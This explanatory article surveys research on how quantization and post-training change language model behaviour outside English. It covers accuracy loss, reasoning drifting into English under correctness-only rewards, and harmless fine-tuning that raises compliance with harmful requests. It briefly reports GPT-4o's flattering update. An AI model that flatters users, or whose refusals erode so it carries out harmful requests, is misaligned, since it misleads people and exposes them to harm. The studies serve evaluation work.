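AWQ, which was used to compress the copy of DeepSeek R1 in which alexchenyu saw a stray 极, instead uses the text to find the inputs that are largest on average. It scales up the weights applied to those inputs before rounding, so that these weights lose less precision. The usual calibration sets for both methods are in English.

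### Automatic scores and human ratings in 2024

The first broad study of the problem came from the AI company Cohere. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) compressed four Cohere models to 8 and 4 bits: Command R+ with 103 billion parameters, Command R with 35 billion, and two Aya 23 models with 35 and 8 billion. Where a method needed calibration text, they used 128 English samples.

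The figures for the Command models are averages of the relative change in score on translated exam questions, translation and language adherence. The Latin-script languages were German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, and those in other scripts were Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

| Model and precision | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 103 billion, 8-bit | −0.1% | −0.1% |
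| 103 billion, 4-bit, step size per group | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| 103 billion, 4-bit, step size per column | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| 35 billion, 4-bit, step size per group | −0.4% | −1.5% |

Mathematics scores fell more. At 4 bits, the 35-billion-parameter model lost 2.2% of its score in English, 13.1% on average in five other languages and 17.3% in Chinese. With the same method, the 103-billion-parameter model lost more in English (4.4%) than in the other languages (3.0%).

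Compression made the model's answers worse but hardly affected which language it answered in. When people wrote to the 103-billion-parameter model in a language other than English, 99.2% of its answers were entirely in that language, both before and after compression to 4 bits with a separate step size for each group of weights.

Marchisio and colleagues also had native-level speakers compare answers from the original 103-billion-parameter model and the same 4-bit version. On 150 demanding prompts, the speakers reported a 16.0% drop in Japanese, where automatic tests had shown 1.7%. In French, the figures were 16.6% and 0.3%.

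The human and automatic percentages are on different scales. The Japanese raters preferred the compressed model 42% of the time, which is 16% less than the 50% expected if the two models were equally good. A model can lose many comparisons by small margins, so its answers weren't necessarily 16% worse. If 42% means 63 wins and 87 losses, chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 6% of the time.

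Raters also reported a drop in English, of 7.4%, compared with 4.6% in both Spanish and Korean. On an easier set of prompts, the drop in English was 10.0%, while the Japanese raters slightly preferred the compressed model. The ratings are good evidence that automatic tests can miss damage in any language, but they do not reliably show which language suffers most.

### Changing the calibration language

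Chimoto and colleagues tested whether other calibration text would help. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ. For each method, they used eight calibration sets with the same number of tokens: English, French, Swahili, Chinese, Xhosa and three mixtures. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text in ten languages, seven of them African.

Perplexity shows how well a model predicts a text. If the model gave the n tokens that actually occur the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

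perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. If compression lowers the last probability to 1/64, the perplexity rises to 8. Lower perplexity is better, but scores are comparable only within one language, because tokenizers split text differently in different languages.

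The results for GPTQ on Llama include these:

| Language | Original | Plain 4-bit rounding | GPTQ, English text | GPTQ, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.33 | 8.33 | 8.30 | 8.18 |
| French | 5.70 | 6.32 | 6.69 | 6.19 |
| Swahili | 6.51 | 7.84 | 8.73 | 7.22 |
| Hausa | 11.01 | 15.67 | 19.00 | 14.30 |
| Xhosa | 69.30 | 84.21 | 89.28 | 77.44 |
| Average of all ten | 15.82 | 19.65 | 21.62 | 18.10 |

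With English calibration text, GPTQ did slightly better than plain rounding in English and worse in all nine other languages, as in the example with two weights. On Llama, the mixture was better than English text even for English. On Qwen, English text gave slightly lower perplexity in English (7.32 against 7.42), but the mixture gave lower perplexity in every other language.

About a third of the largest gain, 3.52 points on Llama, comes from Xhosa alone, whose perplexity is so high that it dominates the average. The calibration mixture that produced this gain also contained exactly the ten languages in the test. A mixture drawn from 112 languages reduced average perplexity by 2.30 points. With AWQ, no calibration set improved the average by more than 0.35 points.

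Calibrating on text in the user's language does not always help. Xhosa text improved results in Xhosa and the related languages Zulu and Sotho, but with GPTQ on Llama, Swahili text made results worse even in Swahili. Chimoto and colleagues attribute this to their Swahili sample, which produced a narrower range of values inside the model than the test texts did.

The gains in accuracy were small. For GPTQ on Llama, replacing English text with the ten-language mixture left average accuracy on a logical inference test unchanged at 45.5%. It raised the average from 65.0% to 65.8% on a story-completion test and from 48.9% to 50.2% on exam questions. The standard error of each exam average was about 1.1 points, so even the largest gain could be noise. A developer loses nothing by using mixed text, but on this evidence few users would notice the difference at 4 bits.

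### Three bits and small models

The damage is much larger at lower precision. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) compressed Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to 3 bits with GPTQ, using 128 English samples. The work is a single-author preprint, and its perplexity figures come from only 32 texts per language.

| Language | Perplexity multiplied by, Qwen | Perplexity multiplied by, Llama |
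|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Spanish | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| French | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Russian | 2.12 | 2.39 |
| Chinese | 2.39 | 2.89 |
| Hindi | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Japanese | 3.04 | 2.79 |
| Korean | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| Arabic | 4.37 | 3.65 |

According to the abstract, damage in other languages is two to four times the damage in English. Dividing each factor by the English factor gives ratios from about 1.2 for Spanish and French to 3.2 for Arabic on Qwen. The abstract's claim fits languages in non-Latin scripts better than it fits Spanish or French.

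On multiple-choice exam questions, the compressed Qwen model's accuracy fell from 64.7 to 41.8% in English, from 52.1 to 30.7% in Japanese and from 50.0 to 28.1% in Korean. All three languages lost 21 to 23 points, although perplexity had risen far more in Japanese and Korean. But guessing gives 25% on questions with four options, so the Japanese and Korean scores could hardly have fallen further. English kept more of its lead over guessing (42%) than Japanese (21%) or Korean (12%).

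Perplexity and accuracy don't always change together, because perplexity depends on the probability of every token, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option the model ranks highest. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49. A shift of two points makes the model answer incorrectly but barely changes the perplexity. A large fall in the probability of the right answer can raise perplexity without changing accuracy, as long as that answer still ranks first.

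Thomas found such a disagreement between perplexity and accuracy when trying to repair the models. For each language, the method trains a small correction on 256 texts in that language and adds it to the compressed layers. On Llama, the corrections removed 69% of the added perplexity outside English, but only 17% of the loss in accuracy. On Qwen, they removed less of the added perplexity (about 64%) but more of the accuracy loss (28%). Limiting the corrections to the first half of Llama's layers improved perplexity further but recovered only 9.5% of the lost accuracy.

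The preprint's explanation is that Llama's largest errors occur in layers 7 to 14 of 28, which leaves many later layers working with damaged results. A correction may therefore improve next-token prediction without restoring what the model needs to answer an exam question. A simpler possibility is that part of the improvement is just the effect of extra training, since the corrections were trained to lower perplexity on web text and the perplexity test used the same kind of text.

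Chimoto and colleagues found that calibration sets with lower perplexity tended to give higher accuracy, but the relationship was often weak. In Chinese, the rank correlation was −0.14 on one test and −0.20 on the other, where −1 would mean that lower perplexity always went with higher accuracy. A developer who checks only perplexity could therefore choose a less accurate compressed model for Chinese.

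### Uneven losses without calibration text

English calibration text can't be the only cause of uneven damage across languages. Plain rounding uses no calibration text, yet in the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B it raised perplexity by 14% in English and 42% in Hausa.

*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026), another single-author study, tested small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models compressed with nf4, a 4-bit format that needs no calibration text. On exam questions with ten options, the larger Gemma model fell from 65.5% to 61.2% in English and from 48.6% to 37.2% in Arabic. The smaller one lost 4.9 points in English but only 0.7 in Arabic. The larger Qwen model lost 3.6 points in Chinese and nothing in English, even though Qwen comes from a Chinese company. Its Hindi score was 3.6% before compression, well below the 10% expected from guessing, so the model was probably failing to give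 valid answers, and the score is a poor measure of its knowledge of Hindi.

In languages a model handles poorly, it may also give the right answer only slightly more probability than a wrong one, so a small change in the weights can reverse its choice. This would fit a pattern that Marie and Fujita (2025) describe in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, in which languages with lower scores before compression tend to lose more.

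### Larger models and commercial services

Marie and Fujita tested translation between English and 55 languages and language varieties, using models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. When quantized to 4 bits, the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters rarely lost more than one point on COMET, a program that rates translations. But with the 4-bit format nf4, the 70-billion-parameter model lost 6.2 points translating from Zulu into English, compared with 0.9 from Polish.

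They also calibrated an 8-billion-parameter model on English text and, separately, on Bengali text, using a method from llama.cpp, a program many people use to run models on their own computers. The method estimates the importance of each weight from a sample text and rounds the important ones more carefully. At 4 bits, the choice of language changed translation scores by no more than 0.2 points, even for Bengali, but at 2 bits Bengali text helped.

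Borgersen and Goodwin used the same family of methods on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They noted that most models compressed this way and shared online rely on a mainly English sample, so they translated one such sample into Norwegian and Malayalam and compared the resulting models at roughly 4, 3 and 2 bits. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, neither translation made a statistically significant difference to scores in English or Norwegian.

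This study is the best evidence against a general harm from English calibration text, but its scope is narrow. Norwegian is closely related to English and uses the Latin alphabet. The study did not test the models in Malayalam or use human raters. Each test had about 2,000 questions, so the study could easily have missed a one-point difference. Together with the AWQ results, it suggests that the calibration language matters mainly for GPTQ and at very low precision.

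Tests of knowledge and translation don't show whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compares five quantization methods and reports that scores on a test with harmful instructions changed less in English than in other languages. But on one test of stereotypes, English scores varied more than French ones.

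None of these experiments tested ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Large developers seldom disclose what precision they run their models at, and outsiders can't compress a model whose weights are secret. A company can also train a model to work at low precision from the start, whereas these studies compressed models after training. The results apply most directly to people who run small open models on their own machines and to companies that host compressed open models for others.

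The results for Cohere's models suggest that moving a large service from 16 to 8 bits would cause an average loss of less than 1% outside English. The 103-billion-parameter model lost 0.2% when only its weights were stored at 8 bits, and 0.8% when its inputs were rounded as well. Losses vary more at 4 bits, and a large model that does well on average may still do badly in Zulu. A user who sees only that answers have got worse can't tell whether the cause is lower precision or a serving fault like those that affected Claude in 2025.

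## Post-training that changes answers in other languages

Post-training changes a model's weights on purpose, for example to make the model better at mathematics, whereas quantization changes them as a side effect of saving memory. A model uses one set of weights for all its languages, so training on text in one language also changes what it does in the others. The other languages often benefit, but sometimes the model becomes less accurate in them or starts using the wrong language.

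### How training in one language reaches another

Developers mostly use two methods for post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce a set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

An invented example shows how the effect spreads. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model reasons in English with probability 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is a score. Weight *a* is added to the score whenever the prompt is a mathematics problem, and weight *b* is added only if the prompt is in English. At first *a* is −1 and *b* is 3.

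A developer then fine-tunes the model on English problems with English solutions. Both weights affect the model's output in every example, so training raises both by the same amount, say 1.

| Prompt | Score before | English reasoning before | Score after | English reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English problem | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |
| Spanish problem | −1 | 27% | 0 | 50% |

The model now reasons in English on half of all Spanish problems, although the training data contained no Spanish. Adding Spanish problems with Spanish solutions would have pushed *a* back down and kept the gain in English. Improvements also spread this way, because a weight that helps to solve an equation can help in any language. In a real model with billions of weights, nobody can predict which effect will be larger, so researchers have to train models and test them.

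### Right answers in the wrong language

Language adherence means that a model answers in the language requested. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, measured it in the visible reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They removed the formulas, split the remaining text into segments and required a language-identification program to label at least half of them as the requested language. They counted a solution as delivered only if it met three conditions:

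J = C ∧ L ∧ T

C means the final answer is correct, L means the reasoning is in the requested language, and T means the model finishes without reaching the length limit or repeating itself endlessly. ∧ means "and".

The test had 70 competition problems, and the models attempted each one 16 times in every language. In Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, solved an average of 90.6% of the problems at least once but delivered only 35.7%. The larger Qwen3-8B solved 92.6% and delivered 30.6%.

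| Language | Solved, 4B | Delivered, 4B | Solved, 8B | Delivered, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Chinese | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 85.7% | 85.7% | 91.4% | 61.4% |
| Spanish | 91.4% | 1.4% | 94.3% | 0% |
| French | 92.9% | 0% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Arabic | 91.4% | 0% | 92.9% | 0% |

The 4B model's average of 35.7% is far from its result in any single language, because it delivered nearly everything it solved in Chinese and Russian and almost nothing in the other three languages, where it reasoned in English. When Li and colleagues gave it problems in English and told it to reason in Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic, it never did.

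These figures matter most to someone who wants to follow the steps, such as a student. Li and colleagues would count a solution with English reasoning as undelivered, even though a user who needs only the final number can still use it.

It is unclear from the paper how much of the 54.9-point gap between 90.6% and 35.7% post-training caused. Alibaba had already post-trained both released models, and Li and colleagues did not test the base models from before that training. Pretraining could therefore also have caused the gap, since its data may contain far more mathematics in English than in French.

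*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, included both base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Before any further training, it checked whether each model wrote at least 2.5% of its reasoning in the language of the prompt. The base models consistently did. Most of the post-trained models passed only in Chinese, though the 8B model also passed in German and Russian. This suggests that Alibaba's post-training reduced reasoning in other languages, but a pass-or-fail test can't show by how much.

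The two papers' results for Russian on the 4B model also seem to conflict. Li and colleagues found that the model reasoned in Russian 99.2% of the time. The two papers used different problems and instructions, so language adherence may depend heavily on the prompt.

### Repairing the language and breaking something else

Li and colleagues then post-trained the 4B model further. They took English solutions to mathematics problems, had a larger Qwen3 model translate most of them into the other five languages, and fine-tuned the 4B model on 43,218 examples. They then started two reinforcement learning runs from the fine-tuned model, one that rewarded only correct answers and one that also rewarded using the requested language. The figures are averages for the five non-English languages.

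| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct, one attempt | In the requested language | Unfinished | Delivered within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 35.7% |
| After fine-tuning in six languages | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 84.6% |
| Then rewarded for correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| Then rewarded for correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 81.7% |

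Fine-tuning almost eliminated the language problem but caused a regression in languages other than English. The share of unfinished solutions in those languages rose from 4.7% to 21.1% because the model got stuck repeating itself. In English, the share fell from 6.8% to 3.2%, so a developer who tested only in English would have concluded that the update made the model better at finishing.

On Li and colleagues' measure, fine-tuning in six languages lowered the model's accuracy in English from 86.2% to 74.1%. Fine-tuning on English alone lowered it to 74.5%, so mixing languages is unlikely to have caused the drop. Li and colleagues think the new examples overwrote some of the mathematical training that Alibaba had given the model.

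The run that rewarded only correct answers undid the repair. Accuracy hardly changed, but adherence dropped from 99.4% to 8.7%. The run used training problems in all six languages, so English-only data did not cause the drop.

The reward can explain the drop. A program that checks only whether the final number is 42 gives the same reward for Spanish and English reasoning. If the model is slightly more accurate in English, its English attempts get a higher reward on average, and training makes them more common. The next table shows an invented example in which a model attempts a Spanish problem eight times, reasoning in Spanish four times and in English four times. Three of the Spanish attempts and all four English attempts are correct. The reward formulas are those used by Li and colleagues, where L is 1 for Spanish and 0 for English.

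| Attempts | Correctness only: C | Language bonus: 0.7C + 0.3L | Bonus only if correct: C(0.7 + 0.3L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, right (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spanish, wrong (1) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| English, right (4) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average for Spanish | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.75 |
| Average for English | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When only correctness is rewarded, the model gets more reward by switching to English. Either bonus reverses this, but the simple one also rewards wrong answers in Spanish. Li and colleagues began training with the simple bonus, and wrong answers in the right language came to account for between 44 and 82% of all the reward. They then switched to the formula that gives no reward for a wrong answer.

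The two reward runs also differed in batch size and length limit, and Li and colleagues trained each only once. Small differences in their results could be chance, but the difference in reward almost certainly caused the 91-point gap in adherence.

### Training on one language and testing on fourteen

Dobler and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. They trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. They trained each model separately in each of eleven languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, and also in a mixture of all eleven. They tested the models in up to fourteen languages.

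A program generated the training puzzles, which covered 62 kinds of task, such as arithmetic, logic and geometry. It made a task harder once the model succeeded in more than 70% of recent attempts. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle. A correct solution earned a reward, with bonuses for the right format and for reasoning in a chosen language, which was English in some runs and the language of the puzzle in others. The training method, GRPO, reinforced solutions that scored above the average of their group of eight.

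Training in one language usually improved results in others. Training in Spanish raised scores on French puzzles by an average of 24.6 points, almost as much as training in French (25.6). Swahili benefited less from training in other languages. Its score rose by 17.3 points after training in English, compared with 32.2 after training in Swahili.

The damage appeared on tasks outside the training set and was greatest on hard mathematics. The figures below are averages over the eleven single-language runs with the bonus for English reasoning, excluding results in each run's training language.

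| Model | Easy mathematics after training | Change in points | Hard mathematics after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 76.8% | +59.9 | 17.4% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.5% | +0.5 | 18.1% | −20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 82.7% | +49.3 | 21.2% | +17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.5% | +0.5 | 21.5% | −18.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.2% | +11.9 | 10.7% | +2.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.8% | +19.1 | 23.9% | −1.2 |

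Qwen3-4B's score on hard problems fell by more than half, while its score on easy ones rose slightly. Even in the training language, its score on hard problems fell by 15.7 points.

After training on the puzzles, the base and post-trained versions of each Qwen3 model in the table have similar scores on hard mathematics, although they started far apart. Qwen3-4B fell from about 39%, and its base version rose from about 3%. Perhaps the puzzles replaced a skill that Alibaba's post-training had added, much as Li and colleagues suspect for their own fine-tuning. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B fits this pattern less well, since it ended at 12.4% and its base version at 7.4%.

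In these experiments, models got worse at hard mathematics in many languages when their training data contained no English prompts. Training on English prompts alone caused only small losses on average, although people usually worry that too much English in the training data will harm other languages. The mixture of eleven languages, in which about one prompt in eleven was English, protected the models less, and some still got much worse.

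Dobler and colleagues also tested the models on tasks with a lot of English content, such as English word problems, which they had kept out of the training set. After training on Swahili or Telugu alone, the post-trained Qwen3 models unexpectedly did far worse on these tasks in other languages, but not in the language they had just been trained on. A company that updated Qwen3 for customers in Kenya and tested it only in Swahili would therefore have missed the damage.

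Dobler and colleagues don't explain why these two languages caused the damage and the other nine did not. Lack of practice in English seems unlikely to be the reason, because the models earned a bonus for reasoning in English during the same training. The mixture also contained Swahili and Telugu but did not have this effect.

The choice of reasoning language also caused losses. When Gemma 3 1B was trained on Swahili puzzles with a bonus for reasoning in Swahili, its score on easy mathematics fell sharply. The score rose when the model was trained on the same puzzles with a bonus for reasoning in English. Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern with Bengali but not with Swahili, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model holds for a larger one from the same family.

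Rewarding a model for reasoning in a single language also affected the language it used for questions in other languages. On questions in languages it had not trained on, such a model reasoned in its training language 51.0% of the time, in the language of the question 35.0% and in English 9.0%. Someone who asks a question in Italian might therefore often get reasoning in Thai from a model trained this way on Thai. Models trained on the mixture with the same kind of bonus reasoned in the language of the question, even when the mixture did not include that language.

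Each run used only one random seed, so some of the odder results for particular models and languages may not recur. Dobler and colleagues also left out a common safeguard, the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. They say it might have reduced the damage, though it could also have limited the gains. They used the same recipe for every model, whereas a commercial developer would probably tune it and stop a run that was going badly. The experiments show that such regressions can happen, but not how often they happen in ChatGPT or Claude.

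### Translated examples and their English originals

In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning on multilingual examples with fine-tuning on their English originals. Their collection has 502,818 examples, about 31% in English and the rest in German, Spanish, French and Italian. They translated some of the originals and had open models rewrite others. They fine-tuned each of nine base models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, once on each version.

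The results look like a trade-off between multilingual and English performance. The multilingual version averaged higher on multilingual tests for seven of the nine models, while the English original averaged higher on English tests, also for seven of the nine. The multilingual version of Qwen3 8B averaged slightly higher on both.

The multilingual version's advantage depends heavily on two of the eight tests in the average. On M-ALERT, a safety test, it did better for all nine models, by 4 to 28 points. Without M-ALERT, it has the higher average for only three models. On XQuAD, a test of answering questions about a text, the English originals did better for eight models. With both tests excluded, the multilingual version has the higher average for eight of the nine.

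Neither test isolates the effect of language. On XQuAD, the multilingual version also did worse in English for eight models, which suggests that the rewritten answers differed in style or content. The safety examples had changed too, because one of the original datasets paired harmful requests with harmful answers, which Baiamonte and colleagues replaced with refusals. If the English version kept the harmful answers, it would have produced less safe models in any language.

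Baiamonte and colleagues don't report the base models' scores, so their comparison shows which fine-tuning data worked better, but not whether either dataset made a model worse. A model fine-tuned only on English may also have improved in German, but by less.

### Ratings from users

People's preferences can affect a model's style as well as its accuracy. Futurism describes ChatGPT's habit of assuring Chinese users that it will catch them steadily, a phrase that many find irritating. ChatGPT also repeats a line from advertisements for the shopping platform Pinduoduo, roughly "help me slash the price". The article cites Wired's suggestion that the cause may be mode collapse, in which training narrows a model's answers to a few favoured ones. This is a guess, and the habit would be a regression only if earlier versions lacked it.

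*Lost in Translation*, by the translation company Ciklopea, repeats without a source the story that a GPT model stopped responding in Croatian because Croatian users gave its answers too many thumbs-down ratings. No first-hand statement by OpenAI staff has been found, so the story is unverified.

The mechanism it illustrates is possible. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI thought this and other changes might have made the model too flattering. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called using thumbs-up data risky because he did not think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

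Low ratings alone would not necessarily make a model stop using a language. Suppose Croatian users give a thumbs-down to 40% of answers and English speakers to 20%. If training compares only answers to the same Croatian question, and users mark all of those answers down equally, the ratings don't favor any of them.

The outcome could be different if the developer uses the ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much users will like an answer. If ratings from all languages are mixed together, the program might learn that Croatian text tends to get low ratings. It would then score an English answer to a Croatian question above an equally good Croatian one, and each round of training would make the language model a little more likely to answer in English. Croatian users would probably give the English answers a thumbs-down too, but this would correct the error only if the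 developer collected the new ratings and trained the reward model on them.

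## Fine-tuning that weakens refusals outside English

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime, but later fine-tuning can undo some of this training even when the new examples have nothing to do with harm. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), researchers trained versions of Llama 3 8B to refuse, then trained them further on 7,473 school mathematics problems. One version refused 60.6% of 520 harmful requests before the mathematics training and 16.2% afterwards. The problems and the requests were all in English, so this weakening is not limited to other languages.

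Harmless examples may weaken refusals because they resemble the examples used for safety training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) compared a model's internal representations of the two sets and found more damage where the representations were similar. Neither study tested harmless examples in Hindi or Portuguese. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of harmless examples in nine languages.

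### Harmless examples in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 ordinary instructions with answers in English, and checked by hand that none dealt with a harmful subject. Gemini then translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of model from each of three families: Google's Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). They used only one language in each run, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

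They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is the matrix of weights in one layer, the fine-tuned layer uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes a million weights. With a rank r of 8, B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so training adjusts only 16,000 numbers. The ratio α/r sets how strongly the correction counts. It was 8 in the main runs and 2 in a gentler comparison.

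The harmful requests came from *SORRY-Bench* by Xie et al. (2025), an English test with 440 requests on 44 topics. Hawkins and colleagues used Google Translate because language models often refused to translate the requests. Native speakers then read all 440 requests in each of the eight other languages and rewrote any that had the wrong meaning. A translation program put the models' answers into English, and a language model trained as a judge for SORRY-Bench classified each answer by whether it carried out the request. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out.

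### Compliance before and after

Hawkins and colleagues give exact rates for the smallest model of each family and three of the training languages. These are the results of the main runs:

| Model | Training language | English test | Test in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | the same |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
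| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | the same |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | the same |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The largest rise, 46.6 points, was in Gemma's English answers after training on Hindi. The smallest rise was 3.9 points, in Llama after training on English. Llama became less compliant in Hindi after Hindi training, and Qwen became less compliant in every row.

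In the main runs with Gemma 3 1B, an English test would have caught the damage. It might not have done so at the gentler setting. After training on Portuguese with α/r = 2, the rates correspond to these numbers of requests:

| Test | Carried out before | Carried out after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 133 of 440 (30.2%) | 162 of 440 (36.8%) | 29 requests, or 6.6 points |
| Portuguese | 78 of 440 (17.7%) | 187 of 440 (42.5%) | 109 requests, or 24.8 points |

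Suppose a developer blocks any update that raises compliance by more than a hypothetical limit of ten points. This update would pass in English but fail by a wide margin in Portuguese. If the developer ran each test once and treated the requests as independent, the English rise would be about twice its standard error, which an optimistic team might attribute to chance. The Portuguese rise would be more than eight times its standard error.

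A trial run in English can also mislead a developer. At the gentler setting, training on English examples raised Llama 3.2 1B's compliance in English only from 34.5% to 35.0%, or about two more requests. The same training with Portuguese examples nearly doubled its compliance in Portuguese, from 13.2% to 25.9%.

Training Gemma 3 4B in languages other than English generally lowered its compliance with harmful requests in English, so the English test could make the model look safer. But its compliance in the training languages rose sharply, and after Portuguese training it carried out four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Llama 3.2 3B's compliance in English rose whatever the training language, but its compliance in the training language rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.

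Hawkins and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning usually has a larger effect in other languages than in English. They divide the compliance rate after training by the rate before. In two-thirds of cases, this ratio was higher for a model trained and tested in another language than for the same model trained and tested in English. But the models mostly started from lower rates outside English, so the same rise in percentage points gives a larger ratio. Gemma 3 1B's compliance rate rose by a factor of 2.5 in Hindi after Hindi training and 2.2 in English after English training, but the English rise was larger in percentage points, at 35.3 against 25.4. The evidence that the effect differs between languages is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is smallest in English.

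In the two 1-billion-parameter models, compliance in the training language rose more when that language had a lot of text online than when it was low-resource, meaning that little text is available for training and testing. The other four models showed no statistically significant relationship between the rise in compliance and the amount of text available.

### Refusals and general ability

Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the models' general ability and their compliance with harmful requests. To check whether fine-tuning had changed ability across the board, they also gave the models a shortened version of a standard exam test and a set of harmless requests, and measured perplexity. Exam scores and compliance rose together in Gemma 3 1B, while in Llama 3.2 1B compliance rose as exam scores fell. Gemma 3 1B carried out about as many harmless requests as before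 but far more harmful ones. Developers therefore can't infer from stable ability scores that refusals are stable too.

This finding is well supported for the English tests. In other languages the only measure of ability was perplexity, which is a poor guide to whether a model can write a usable answer. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, warns that safety and language proficiency are intertwined, so tests may overestimate how well a model refuses. A model that writes poor Hindi may be unable to carry out a harmful request, which the judge then records as non-compliance. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that this might explain the low compliance rates outside English before fine-tuning. If training improves the model's Hindi, compliance can rise without any change in what it refuses. Better Hindi can't fully explain the rise, though, because Gemma 3 1B also became much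 more compliant in English after training on Hindi.

Lower compliance can also mean that the model is damaged. After fine-tuning, Qwen3 0.6B carried out fewer harmless requests as well as fewer harmful ones, which suggests that it was losing the ability to answer. When Hawkins and colleagues trained models on the same examples five times, compliance often fell to zero, probably for the same reason. A safety test needs to include some harmless requests, because otherwise a model that can no longer answer anything will get the best score.

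### Why the model families differ

To look for a cause inside the models, Hawkins and colleagues computed what they call a safety direction. They gave each model 44 harmful and 44 harmless requests in English, recorded the activations in one of its later layers, and subtracted the average for the harmless requests from that for the harmful ones. They then measured how much fine-tuning had changed this difference.

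Suppose, with invented figures, that the layer holds only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The safety direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). If fine-tuning changes the harmful average to (2.5, 1.5) and the harmless average stays the same, the new direction is (1.5, 0.5), so it has moved by (−0.5, 0.5), a distance of about 0.7. A real layer holds far more numbers, so the researchers reduced the movements to two dimensions before measuring them.

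In both Llama models, compliance rose most in the versions where the direction had moved least. In the larger Gemma and Qwen models, the versions where it moved least refused more than the original, and the versions where it moved more refused at rates closer to the original's. Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B showed no consistent pattern. English training moved the direction furthest in five of the six models, yet often changed compliance the least.

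Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small movement leaves a model uncertain about a request, and that Llama then tends to comply while the larger Gemma and Qwen models tend to refuse. This is an interpretation of a correlation, as the study did not measure uncertainty. The English-trained versions, which had large movements and small changes in compliance, may account for much of the correlation by themselves. The measurements used only English requests, so they don't explain why Gemma 3 4B refused more in English but complied four times as often in Portuguese.

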